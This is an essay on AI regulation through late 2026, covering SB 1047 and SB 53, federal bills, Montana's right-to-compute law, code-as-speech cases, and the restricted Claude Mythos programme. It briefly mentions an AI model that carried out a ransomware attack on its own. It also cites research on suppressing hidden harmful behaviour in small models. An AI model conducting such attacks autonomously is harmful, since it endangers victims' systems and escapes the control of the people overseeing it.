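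Andrew Ng, who co-founded the research group Google Brain, objected to regulating models at all. He compared a model to an electric motor, which people can put in a blender, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb. Like Howard, he wanted the law to regulate uses instead. That works well for most harms, but if a model could guide a novice through making a virus, the harmful use might happen in private, where no regulator would see it. Checking the model would be one of the few chances to stop it.

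Meta objected that the bill would discourage open releases of model weights, which startups and small businesses rely on. The bill would have made a company that published weights liable for failing to take reasonable care over modified copies, even though it could not control those copies.

Some of these objections concern duties on startups themselves, but most startups would have had none. The duties would have applied only to a new laboratory with more than $100 million to spend on one model, or a firm with well over $10 million to spend on fine-tuning. The claim about open weights is different, because a startup with no duties under the bill could still lose access to a model. If Meta had stopped publishing its weights, the firm reading medical scans would have lost the model it builds on.

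That fear was reasonable. Because users can cheaply remove an open model's safeguards, Meta would have had to assess what a new model could do without them. The bill was meant to stop the release of models that would greatly help a terrorist, while models that would help only a little would have raised little concern. But tests are unreliable for the models in between, and a company's lawyers will usually advise it to keep the weights of those models private.

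But startups could have kept using the open models they already had. Llama 3.1 405B, the largest model Meta had released when the legislature voted, took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ calculations to train, less than half the bill's threshold. DeepSeek v3 came out that December, and its developer estimated that computing for the final training run cost about $5.6 million. The bill would have covered neither model. Startups might have lost access to some later, larger open models, but that is a smaller loss than opponents described. DeepSeek v3 also showed a weakness in the bill, since a developer could make a very capable model for a small fraction of the $100 million threshold.

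### The replies, and the claim about prison

Wiener called the bill a "commonsense measure" that put into law what large AI companies had already promised to do, according to ASIS's *California’s Legislature Passes Major AI Regulation to Implement Safety, Security Measures*. If they were keeping those promises, the extra cost to them would have been modest, but a new laboratory that had promised nothing would have had more to do.

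Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two of the researchers who developed modern neural networks, supported the bill. In a letter with the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the law professor Lawrence Lessig, they called it the bare minimum for effective regulation and said it was light compared with the risks. This argument will not persuade anyone who thinks those risks are remote, and much of the dispute over SB 1047 was about how likely a catastrophe was.

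Anthropic at first declined to support the bill. It objected to a proposed regulatory division and to letting the state punish a developer before any harm had occurred. In August 2024 the legislature dropped the division and narrowed the state's power to act before harm. It also replaced a duty to give "reasonable assurance" of safety with a duty to take reasonable care. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then wrote to Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks, but that the company was not certain.

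Some opponents also told founders that they could go to prison. Y Combinator warned in its letter that developers could be jailed for failing to foresee how others would misuse their software, and a partner at Andreessen Horowitz made a similar claim on a podcast. Earlier drafts of the bill required developers to certify their compliance under penalty of perjury. But perjury means knowingly lying under oath, so a founder who made an honest mistake about a model's dangers would not have committed it. Wiener corrected the claim in an open letter in July, and the Brookings Institution, a think tank, later listed it among the misrepresentations of the bill. The August amendments removed the perjury clause, and the final text set only civil penalties for developers' violations.

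### Newsom's reasons for the veto

Newsom agreed that California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting. He objected mainly to the bill's use of size and cost to decide which models to regulate. He wrote that smaller, specialised models might prove as dangerous or more so, and that a law that ignored them could give the public a false sense of security. He also complained that the bill did not consider whether a system made critical decisions, handled sensitive data or worked in a high-risk setting, and that it applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large model.

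Newsom also mentioned the danger to innovation. Upadhyay, Bandi and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, write that criticism of this kind killed the bill. It surely influenced the politics, but it does not fit well with Newsom's main objection, which was to the $100 million threshold. That threshold protected startups, and a law that also covered small, cheap models would cover many more of them.

Computing cost is a crude measure of a model's danger, as DeepSeek v3 showed. But a developer knows the cost before training starts, so a small firm can tell without hiring a lawyer that the law does not apply to it. A law based on what a model can do would target dangerous models more accurately, but a firm would have to test its model to find out whether the law covered it.

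### SB 53 and the move to transparency

Newsom asked a group of experts, led by Li and others, to recommend another approach. Their June 2025 report favoured making developers disclose more. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) observed that state bills after SB 1047 focused more on transparency and less on liability. Wiener wrote one of them, SB 53, and Newsom signed it exactly a year after the veto.

| | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, in force since January 2026 |
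|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10²⁶ calculations and $100 million | Over 10²⁶ calculations |
| Revenue threshold | None | Over $500 million a year for the heaviest duties |
| Safety plan | Required, and had to show reasonable care | Large developers must publish one and follow it |
| Release of a dangerous model | Forbidden if the risk was unreasonable | Not forbidden |
| Ability to shut down | Required | Not required |
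| Outside audit | Every year | Not required |
| Largest fine | 10 per cent of training computing, then 30 per cent | $1 million per violation |

The revenue threshold matters most to a new laboratory with $150 million and no sales. Under SB 53 it must still publish some information about each new model and report serious incidents, but it does not need a detailed safety plan. Startups that use a service or fine-tune a model cheaply have no obligations under either bill.

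SB 53 requires less of developers than SB 1047 would have, which makes it weaker on safety. A developer can comply by describing a weak plan honestly. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the AI blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic wrote one framework to satisfy SB 53 and kept a separate policy for its real decisions. If he is right, the law has produced paperwork without changing what the company does.

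It is still unclear whether SB 53 has affected startups. The law has been in force for only eleven months, and its heaviest duties fall on companies with revenues that few startups will reach, so any direct effect should be tiny. An indirect effect would appear as fewer or later open-weight releases, but companies change release plans for many reasons. For example, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote in July 2025, before SB 53 became law, that the company would need to be careful about what it chose to open. A convincing study would have to compare developers just above and just below the law's thresholds, and there are very few of either.

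New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois will require yearly independent audits from 2028, according to Tam, in *United States*. Even laws with few requirements can be expensive for a medium-sized developer if each state's version differs slightly. That is a better reason to pass one national law than to have no law at all.

Upadhyay and colleagues propose a rule that would help small developers without placing demands on them. Any company that released a frontier model would have to publish the weights of a miniature version, between 0.5 and 5 per cent of its size, within three months. They estimate the cost at about $93,000 for a miniature with 8 billion parameters. Outsiders could then use the miniature to look for safety methods that also work on the large model. In one experiment they cite, researchers suppressed a hidden harmful behaviour in a very small model,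 then adapted the method to models three to six times larger, where it cut how often the behaviour appeared from nearly 100 per cent to under 5 per cent. This is encouraging but not conclusive, because frontier models are hundreds of times larger. The proposal would not stop anyone from misusing the large model, so it could supplement a safety law but not replace one. Upadhyay and colleagues work at Martian, an AI company that might itself find the miniature models useful.

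### The bills before Congress in December 2026

By June 2026 Anthropic was arguing, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, that AI was advancing too fast for disclosure to be enough and that governments had to play a larger part. Members of Congress have since proposed bills that go further than SB 1047. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), an article in the newsletter Transformer, compares three that would each set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* and Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) describe two more proposals.

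| Proposal | Main power over a model | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act (Schiff) | No release without approval; independent organisations do the testing | Introduced 3 December |
| FRONTIER Act, revised (Trahan) | Independent organisations check developers; no binding federal safety standards | First version introduced in July, revised in November |
| SAFE AI Act (Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy) | Government evaluators work inside companies and test models before use | Discussion draft |
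| American AI Security Act (Gottheimer and Lawler) | The National Security Agency reviews models before release | Introduced 10 November |
| AI Kill Switch Act (Lieu and Moran) | Homeland Security can order a slowdown or shutdown after an incident | Introduced in July |

The MONITOR Act would be the greatest change for anyone waiting to use a new model. It would bar developers from releasing an advanced model without approval, whereas SB 1047 would have left them to judge the risk themselves and answer for it later. Hashim and colleagues think the act would in effect make the Trump administration's current practice official, although the president's executive order of June 2026 disclaimed mandatory licensing.

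The American AI Security Act would limit how long slow officials could delay a model. The National Security Agency would have 30 days to review it, with a possible 30 more, and the developer could release it if the government missed the deadline. A startup planning a product around the model would know that an unfinished review could hold it up for at most 60 days. Where a model needs explicit approval, an understaffed office can delay it without ever deciding that it is dangerous.

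The SAFE AI Act is the strictest of the three that Hashim and colleagues compare. It would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against other people, and let the government limit how fast a developer increases its models' abilities. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most of the other measures would take 18 months to start, a long delay given how quickly AI changes.

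Most of these proposals target large developers. The AI Kill Switch Act would apply only if the computing used to train a system cost over $100 million and the operator had earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous year, so a new laboratory with no sales would be exempt. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that the FRONTIER Act would place the lightest requirements on companies that only use other firms' AI tools. FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that an earlier draft from the same sponsors excluded developers with revenues of $50 million or less.

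A proposal from Representative Pramila Jayapal is an exception. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026), AI companies worth less than $1 billion would need a charter from a new federal authority, and larger ones would need the approval of Congress. The proposal does not define an AI company, so even the startup with the legal research assistant might need permission to operate. The fear that safety law shuts out startups is justified in this case, but the proposal is only an outline that Jayapal has not introduced as a bill.

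### Amodei's plan and the charge of regulatory capture

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November 2026, Amodei (2026) outlines a federal law that would include risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators inside the laboratories, limits on using AI to build better AI, and control over the speed of progress at the frontier. In an Axios column, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, VandeHei and Allen (2026) report that the government could block training or releases, and that a developer would wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one. That wait need not delay sales, since it applies to the developer's in-house use of the model.

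David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council of advisers on science and technology, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that rules or regulators come to serve the established firms they were meant to control. Sacks argued that audits and evaluators are fixed costs, which a big laboratory with one family of models can absorb. He said they would not work for the many small custom models that businesses now use.

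Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) cites as a precedent the US Civil Aeronautics Board, which decided which airlines could fly which routes and in 40 years never approved a new major carrier. That history is a good warning about the MONITOR Act, because a body that approves every release could come to favour companies it knows. It is a weaker objection to SB 53, which gives no official the power to keep a competitor out. Townhall does not name any startup that SB 53 has harmed.

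SB 1047 was an unlikely case of regulatory capture, because OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed it. The suspicion is more reasonable now, because by 2026 the heads of several leading laboratories were asking for regulation. In Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, says that many people in these companies sincerely believe in the dangers, but that the companies are also commercially vulnerable. The article cites an estimate that open-weight models were just over four months behind the best closed American ones. A law that slowed the developers of open-weight models would be worth a great deal to Anthropic, whatever its motives.

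The details of a law are better evidence of capture than anyone's motives. In October Sacks attacked a draft bill from Anthropic that treated models trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations as frontier models, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). Sacks thought some of its ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies but that it would eventually cover much of Silicon Valley. A threshold based only on calculations does have this fault. If 10²⁵ calculations cost $10 million today and the price halves twice, any startup with $2.5 million can reach it. SB 1047 avoided this by adding the $100 million condition, which would have let firms use more computing as it became cheaper without being covered. Congress could do the same. According to Lawfare, Amodei has repeatedly said regulation should spare smaller companies that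 are not at the frontier.

Sparing small firms, however, can leave smaller models unregulated, and VandeHei and Allen point out that safety advocates worry about those too, especially ones that people can download and alter. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 partly because it left small models out, while Sacks objects that Amodei's plan would bring them in, so no threshold can satisfy both men. If small models become dangerous enough to need rules, the rules will burden small firms, and someone will have to decide whether the public should help pay for the tests.

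Safety advocates attacked the same Anthropic draft for the opposite reason. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argued that it was weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might even make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reported that Anthropic said it would revise the draft. Promoting a weak bill would also be a kind of capture, since a company can gain as much from a weak law that prevents a strong one as from a strict law that hurts its rivals.

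The liability terms Amodei outlined in November are less favourable to Anthropic than critics had expected. Townhall had complained that his first essay, in September, left out product liability, which would cost Anthropic money and burden small firms less because it grows with the harm a product does. In the November essay, in a passage thezvi quotes, Amodei wrote that obeying a new law should not protect a company from being sued for carelessness.

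Sacks also asked why the laboratories need a law. In a September post reproduced in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026), he said that Anthropic and OpenAI had a duopoly at the frontier and could simply slow down. Anthropic has slowed a little, delaying the start of training for its next model by six weeks. But if its lead over open-weight models is about four months, it would lose most of that lead by pausing alone for three. Amodei answered that "the only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law".

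Sacks also said that METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, was too close to Anthropic's investors and staff to be independent. The SAFE AI Act would avoid that problem by using government evaluators, if the government can find them. Vivek Chilukuri of the Center for a New American Security says in *Debatable* (Chalfant, 2026) that officials are so far behind that they often don't know what to ask, so they need the industry's help. Jeff Hauser of the Revolving Door Project, which monitors corporate influence on government, replies that AI companies should be regulated but should not write the regulations. Legislators can take technical advice from Anthropic without letting it choose the threshold.

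None of these federal proposals was law in early December 2026. The White House had given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors, but Trump opposed binding regulation. Bills that Congress does not pass by early January will lapse and need to be reintroduced. In the new Congress, Democrats will have 56 senators and at least 259 representatives, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, thinks an AI bill could probably get the 60 votes needed in the Senate. Overriding a veto would take 67 senators and 290 representatives, so even if every Democrat voted for the bill, it would need 11 Republican senators and about 30 Republican representatives.

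## Montana's right to compute, 2025

SB 1047 would have required the developers of California's most expensive AI models to take reasonable care that they were safe. Montana's Right to Compute Act (SB 212) instead puts the burden on the government, by limiting when state and local officials can restrict people's use of computers and software. Governor Greg Gianforte signed it on 16 April 2025, according to Montana Free Press' *2025 Capitol Tracker* (2025). *Safeguarding Computational Liberty in America*, which argues for copying the act and was published by the James Madison Institute, a think tank, calls Montana the first jurisdiction in the world to pass such a law.

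### What the government has to prove

Under the Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025), any limit that state or local officials place on people's freedom to "privately own or make use of computational resources for lawful purposes" must be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to fulfill a compelling government interest". Computational resources include hardware, software, algorithms, networks and any other digital or analogue tool that helps people compute.

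The wording about a compelling interest comes from strict scrutiny, the hardest test that US courts apply to laws limiting fundamental rights. For an ordinary business regulation, courts usually require only that the legislature had a rational reason. Under strict scrutiny, the government must prove that it has a compelling interest, meaning a purpose, such as preventing deaths, that is important enough to justify limiting a basic right. Saving an office some paperwork would not be enough. The government must also prove that its rule is narrowly tailored, meaning that it restricts little more than the purpose requires. If a data centre's fans keep a town awake, a limit on noise at night is narrowly tailored, unlike a ban on owning servers. The proportionality test involves similar questions, but strict scrutiny starts with a stronger presumption against the restriction.

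The act gives four examples of compelling interests: preventing fraud, protecting people from those who knowingly distribute harmful deepfakes, stopping nuisances from data centres, and ensuring that critical infrastructure run by AI has a risk management policy. Because these are only examples, a court could add others, such as preventing a cyberattack on hospitals.

The act is less clear about which restrictions have to pass the test. It describes them as infringing "citizens' fundamental rights to property and free expression". The act is sweeping if every limit on computing counts as an infringement, but it adds little if a challenger must first prove that a particular limit infringes one of those rights, because courts already protect fundamental rights. The legislature's statement of intent supports the broad reading, since it applies the test to "any restrictions". But in the preamble,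 legislators wrote only that some proposed restrictions may infringe constitutional rights.

The act also places one duty on users of AI. Anyone who lets an AI system control critical infrastructure must write a reasonable risk management policy, though only after putting the system into use. The act sets no penalty for failing to. The original bill would also have required a way to shut such systems down, but legislators removed that requirement. They also removed wording from an earlier Montana Legislature draft that limited compelling interests to "public health or safety". In Mackinac Center's *Right to compute moves forward in other states* (2026), one of the act's supporters still described both provisions as part of the law.

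### Supporters, critics and other states

State senator Daniel Zolnikov sponsored the bill, and the Montana senate approved it unanimously. In the preamble, legislators argued that new computing technology brings economic growth and that governments were proposing far-reaching limits on its private use. They also acknowledged that industry leaders thought some powerful uses could endanger public health and safety.

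ALEC, the American Legislative Exchange Council, drafts model bills for state legislators and promotes its own version of the act. It argues that such a law moves the burden of proof from the citizen to the government. In its guide for legislators, ALEC warns that broad licensing rules could keep new firms out of the market, according to Broadband Breakfast's *American Legislative Exchange Council Releases State Artificial Intelligence Policy Toolkit* (2026). Taylor Barkley of the Abundance Institute, which also promotes these laws, denied that they leave AI unregulated, pointing out that fraud and harassment would remain illegal.

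The Mackinac Center reports that opponents of a similar bill in Ohio worried about how much water data centres use. According to the compliance firm Captain Compliance, other critics thought Montana's law protected too little because it still allows measures such as age checks if they meet the legal standard.

A bigger problem for AI safety is that the government must demonstrate the need for a rule, which is hard without past cases of the disaster it aims to prevent. Legislators could offer laboratory tests and uplift studies, but a judge might find these too speculative. A small town might also drop a sensible rule because it could not afford to defend it in court. Supporters can reply that officials often exaggerate dangers and that a right is worth little if a vague fear can override it. That reply is convincing for most uses of a computer, but less so for a rare danger that could kill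 thousands of people.

New Hampshire came close to passing a similar law. A House committee backed the bill 15 to 0 and the full House passed it in March 2026, but the Senate sent it for further study in May, according to the New Hampshire General Court's *HB1124* (2026). It did not become law, according to Citizens Count's *HB 1124* (2026). LegiList's *CACR 6* (2026) records that in January the House had rejected an amendment to add a right to compute to the state constitution. Similar bills in Ohio and South Carolina were in committee in March 2026.

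### Two invented rules

Suppose a Montana city bans anyone from owning more than seven of the specialised chips that run large AI models, saying it wants to prevent cyberattacks. The ban would stop a firm from running Llama 3.1 405B on its own machines, since that model needs at least eight chips.

The ban clearly restricts private ownership of hardware. To decide whether the owner has a "lawful purpose", a court would probably look at what the owner does with the chips. The city might argue that owning an eighth chip is no longer lawful, but that argument could be used to justify any ban. Preventing cyberattacks could well count as a compelling interest, but the ban would almost certainly fail because it covers hospitals, universities and film studios as well as criminals, and a criminal could rent chips in another state. Punishing attacks or registering unusually large purchases would restrict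 far fewer people.

Suppose a state agency requires every developer to test a new model for dangerous abilities before releasing it. The act's definition of government action includes a "test" or "permit" that restricts the usual use of a computational resource by its owner or the owner's guests. It is unclear from the text whether this covers the agency's requirement. A developer could argue that it owns the model and that selling access is the usual use. The agency could reply that the developer remains free to run the model, and that the act does not protect supplying it to strangers.

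If the act does apply, the result would depend on which models the rule covers. A rule that made a startup test a medical scan reader for its ability to design viruses would probably fail. A rule limited to models that cost more than $100 million to train, and to dangers such as mass casualties, would have a much better chance. The developer might propose a milder alternative, such as publishing a safety plan as SB 53 requires, but a plan does not show what an untested model can do. A rule that also made the developer wait for official approval would be harder to defend, because the agency would have to show why a test and a report were not enough.

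### What the act does not protect

The act protects negative liberty by limiting interference from one set of officials. It does not entitle anyone to a chip or an account with an AI company.

| Who restricts access | What the act does |
|---|---|
| A Montana city or state agency | Requires it to justify the restriction |
| The Montana legislature, in a later law | Little, because legislators can amend or repeal the act |
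| Another state | Nothing |
| The US government | Nothing, because the act does not override federal law |
| An AI company | Nothing |

Legislators tried to give the right a firmer basis by declaring that the state constitution's protections of property and expression already include it. If judges agreed, a later legislature could not simply repeal the right. But judges need not accept the legislature's reading of the constitution. New Hampshire's amendment would have avoided this difficulty.

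The act's main gap for a small firm is that it does not limit AI companies. A Montana security firm could not have used the act to demand Mythos Preview from Anthropic, and the act would not have helped Latitude when OpenAI told the company to change AI Dungeon. The act also leaves intellectual property law unchanged.

Despite these gaps, the act could help a firm that runs an open-weight model on its own computers, because local officials may be the people most able to interfere with it. But most small firms rent their AI from large companies, and the restrictions they have faced so far came from those companies or the federal government.

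### The encryption cases

To challenge a federal restriction, a firm needs a federal right, usually freedom of speech under the First Amendment to the US Constitution. The argument that publishing code is speech comes from disputes in the 1990s over encryption, which scrambles messages so that only the intended recipient can read them. The government required a licence to export encryption software, including by posting it on the internet, because encryption could hide foreign communications from American intelligence agencies.

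Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption method called Snuffle. The State Department classed it as a munition and told him he needed a licence, even for his academic paper. He sued in 1995 and won. In the appeal, *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*, Judge Fletcher (1999) wrote that source code, the text a programmer writes, is "meant to be read and understood by humans". Cryptographers use it to express ideas precisely, much as mathematicians use equations. The government argued that code is different because it can control a computer, but Fletcher rejected the idea that speech loses its protection if it has any practical function.

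The licence was therefore a prior restraint, a rule that stops people from publishing until an official agrees. US courts are especially suspicious of such rules. Fletcher applied three conditions from an earlier Supreme Court case: the delay must be short and have a fixed limit, a court must be able to review the decision quickly, and the official must go to court and prove that the restriction is justified. The encryption rules failed because officials had 90 days to decide but could refer an application to the president, who had no deadline, and because an applicant who lost could not go to court.

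Bernstein's victory did not last as a precedent, because the appeals court agreed to rehear the case and withdrew Fletcher's opinion. The government then loosened its rules, and in 2003 a judge ended the case because Bernstein no longer had standing to sue, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*.

Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption code on the website for his course on computers and the law. Officials let him export a printed chapter containing such code but said an electronic copy might need a licence. In *Junger v. Daley*, Judge Martin (2000) held that the First Amendment protects source code. He compared it to a musical score, which most people cannot read but musicians use to communicate.

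Martin called for intermediate scrutiny, a milder test than strict scrutiny, under which the government needs an important reason rather than a compelling one. It must still show that the harms are "real, not merely conjectural" and that its rule will reduce them. He accepted that national security could outweigh free speech, and sent the case back without deciding whether the export rules could stand. Neither case, therefore, gave code as much protection as the slogan "code is speech" implies.

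A more recent decision, *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*, narrowed the argument. Defense Distributed, which publishes files for 3D-printing guns, challenged a New Jersey law against giving such files to unlicensed people. Judge Krause (2026) held that the First Amendment can cover code, but not code that is purely functional. She noted that an act such as robbing a bank does not become speech merely because it can teach people how to do it. To decide whether code is covered, a court has to look at the kind of code, who is communicating with whom, and what the code is for. Defense Distributed lost because it had not given the court enough of these facts.

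### Whether model weights are speech

In *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, the law professor Rozenshtein (2024) prints the source code for a toy model next to a set of weights to show how they differ. Someone who knows a little Python can follow the code, but even an expert cannot read a meaning in the weights. To find out what a model does, people have to run it or analyse it with other software. He argues that weights are more like a tool than a statement, because developers share them mainly so that other people's computers can use them.

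Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, similarly think the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms used to train a model, because engineers write and discuss them, but not the weights that result. Trevino and Nikolich (2026), in *Securing the Weights*, also argue that sharing weights is conduct rather than speech.

One objection is that scientists publish data that nobody can understand by looking at it, such as raw seismograph readings. Rozenshtein answers that seismograph data describes the world, whereas people use weights mainly to make a computer do something. But some researchers study weights and share them so that others can check their findings. In a 2001 case about software that unlocked DVDs, an appeals court treated even machine-readable code as speech when one programmer shared it with another, although it upheld the restriction. A university that published a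 small model's weights with a research paper might therefore have a good case under Krause's test, while a startup that wanted the weights to run a product would have a much weaker one.

The startup might have a stronger case if it relied on its right to use the model. Rozenshtein accepts that a government could not ban a video game just because nobody reads its machine code, since players have rights too. People use language models to write, and Mark and Scher expect courts to protect the results as human speech. This argument is strongest when a restriction leaves people with no way to use the model. If they can still use it through a paid service, as Rozenshtein notes most people do, a ban on publishing the weights restricts that right much less.

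Others would go further. *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment* (Paradis, 2024) draws on a Supreme Court decision that treated social media companies' choices about content like a newspaper's editorial judgement. The digital rights group EFF, which represented Bernstein, argues that limits on access to AI models raise the same concerns as the old encryption rules, but accepts that serious cyber risks may justify limited regulation. The policy writer Dean Ball, quoted in Zvi's *The Once And Future Fable #5*, thinks free speech is central to the legal future of AI but that its defenders need a better argument than "code is speech".

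The government could regulate weights even if judges decided that they are speech. Mark and Scher think courts would probably allow a law requiring approval before release if it included proper safeguards. The American AI Security Act has a fixed review period, which would help it meet the first of Fletcher's three conditions. An approval system with no deadline would be much easier to challenge.

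By early December 2026, no court had decided whether model weights are speech. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* reports that Legion LegalTech, a legal technology company, sued over the June order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, arguing in part that the law protects "informational materials" from such controls. The company dropped the case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. GigaLaw's *Judge Says U.S. Ban Violated Anthropic’s First Amendment Rights* describes a ruling Anthropic won against the Trump administration, but that case concerned the government's blacklisting of the company as a supply-chain risk.

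The Supreme Court may clarify the law on code before anyone brings it a case about model weights. In August, Defense Distributed asked the Court to decide whether the First Amendment automatically covers code that communicates something, or covers it only with further evidence that the code is expressive. New Jersey filed its opposition on 25 November, according to the U.S. Supreme Court's docket for *Defense Distributed v. Davenport* (2026), and the Court had not yet said whether it would hear the case.

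## Claude Mythos and sale to vetted organisations only, 2026

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced a model, Claude Mythos Preview, and said it did not plan to offer it to the general public. About 50 organisations could use it to look for flaws in important software. Everyone else had to keep using weaker models. They could not challenge the decision under a law like Montana's, because a private company had made it.

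### The model and its first users

Mythos Preview was a general-purpose model, like the ones Anthropic already sold, but its skill with software worried the company. *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic's announcement of the programme of that name, reports that the model had found thousands of serious flaws unknown to the software's makers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. A 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, let an attacker crash any machine running it just by connecting. A 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg was in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching the problem.

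The model could also turn flaws into working attacks. Anthropic's previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6, had found several flaws in the Firefox browser but built a working attack from them only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times when Anthropic repeated the experiment.

Anthropic wanted the owners of important software to repair it before attackers had a similar tool, and thought there was little time. In June, its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) predicted that many other AI companies would have comparable models within 6 to 12 months and might release them without safeguards against misuse.

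The launch partners were Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. Anthropic admitted more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It promised participants up to $100 million of free use, after which they would pay $25 per million tokens sent to the model and $125 per million received. It also gave $4 million to groups that support open-source software, which anyone can read and reuse and which volunteers often maintain.

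Access widened in steps over the next six months.

| Date in 2026 | Who gained access | What they could use |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | About 50 organisations | Mythos Preview |
| 2 June | About 150 more, in over 15 countries | Mythos Preview |
| 9 June | Anyone who paid | Fable 5, the next Mythos model with safeguards |
| 21 August | Businesses on Anthropic's Enterprise plan | Scans of their own code by Mythos 5, but not the model itself |
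| 6 October | Security teams that passed verification | One of three tiers of access, each including Mythos 5.1 |

The current version, Mythos 5.2, is still only for vetted users, but it costs about two-thirds less than Mythos Preview did. Anthropic usually stores data for 30 days, but verified security customers who already had an agreement that it would store nothing can keep that agreement for now. Anthropic plans to replace this exception with automated checks that run on data in the customer's own storage.

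Simon Willison (2026), who was not on the list of partners, supported the decision in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*. He noted that calling a model too dangerous to release is a great way to create excitement about it. But he looked up the OpenBSD repair in the public records and confirmed that the surrounding code was about 27 years old. He thought the risks were credible and that giving trusted teams extra time was a reasonable trade-off, writing, "I can live with that." Extra time is easier to defend than a permanent list of approved customers, so his support depends on how the partners used that time.

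### Flaws found and flaws repaired

By 22 May the partners and Anthropic had found more than 10,000 flaws that they rated high or critical, the two most serious grades, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (2026). Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic for many websites, found 2,000 flaws in its most important systems, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 in a single version of Firefox. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (Happe, Cito and Wachter, 2026) reports that Mozilla made 423 security fixes to the browser in April, compared with an average of 21.5 a month in 2025.

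The 271 Firefox repairs are the best evidence for the programme because they protect anyone who updates the browser, including people with no access to Mythos. For most of the partners' other flaws, the public knows only that someone found them. Security researchers usually keep a flaw secret for up to 90 days so that the software's owner can repair it. This is sensible, but it makes it hard for outsiders to judge how much safer the software has become.

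Progress was much slower in open-source software. Anthropic had used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 projects and reported 530 serious flaws to their maintainers, but only 75 had been fixed by 22 May. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they could not keep up. Checking also took time, because Anthropic or an outside security firm reproduced each flaw before reporting it, unless the maintainers had asked for unchecked reports. Anthropic had sent 1,129 of these. Cloud Security Alliance's *Project Glasswing* (2026) counted 97 fixes for 1,596 reported flaws in early June.

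Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a company that sells data on software flaws, examined Anthropic's public ledger in September and gave these figures in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026).

| Stage | Number of findings |
|---|---|
| Everything Anthropic said it had found | 26,153 |
| Entered in the ledger | 2,736 |
| – reported, with no confirmed repair | 2,096 |
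| – repaired | 202 |
| – withdrawn or duplicate | 247 |
| – not yet reported | 191 |

Anthropic's dashboard gave a higher figure, 421 repairs, and Garrity could not reconcile the two. Even 421 is under 2 per cent of the 26,153 findings. But many of the findings were minor, and nobody had yet checked most of them, so the share repaired is not a measure of how much danger remained.

Garrity doubted Anthropic's claim that about 91 per cent of the findings it had checked were real, because the ledger contained more withdrawn or duplicate entries than repaired ones. That comparison is unfair, because repairing a flaw takes longer than withdrawing a mistaken report. The 247 withdrawn or duplicate entries make up 9 per cent of the ledger, which is consistent with Anthropic's figure, though the share could rise as maintainers work through the rest. Garrity's point about severity is stronger. Of the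 flaws rated by both Anthropic's model and the maintainers, the model rated 91.5 per cent as serious and the maintainers only 51.3 per cent.

A head start helps only if defenders use it. In the invented example of the 20,000 small firms, each month of repairs halved the remaining danger. Mozilla may have reduced its risk at something like that rate, but the open-source projects clearly did not. Withholding the model for longer would have helped them little without more people to check and repair the flaws. Meanwhile, attackers were making progress with other tools. In a ransomware operation, criminals lock a victim's files and demand payment. Happe and colleagues describe one in July as the first on record that an AI model had carried out entirely by itself.

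### Whether other models could find the same flaws

The security expert Bruce Schneier thought attackers could already have found the same flaws with models on general sale. If so, withholding Mythos Preview did little good. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, he called the programme "a fantastic PR move" and said it was simply untrue that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. He also objected to Anthropic asking people to trust its figures without seeing the details.

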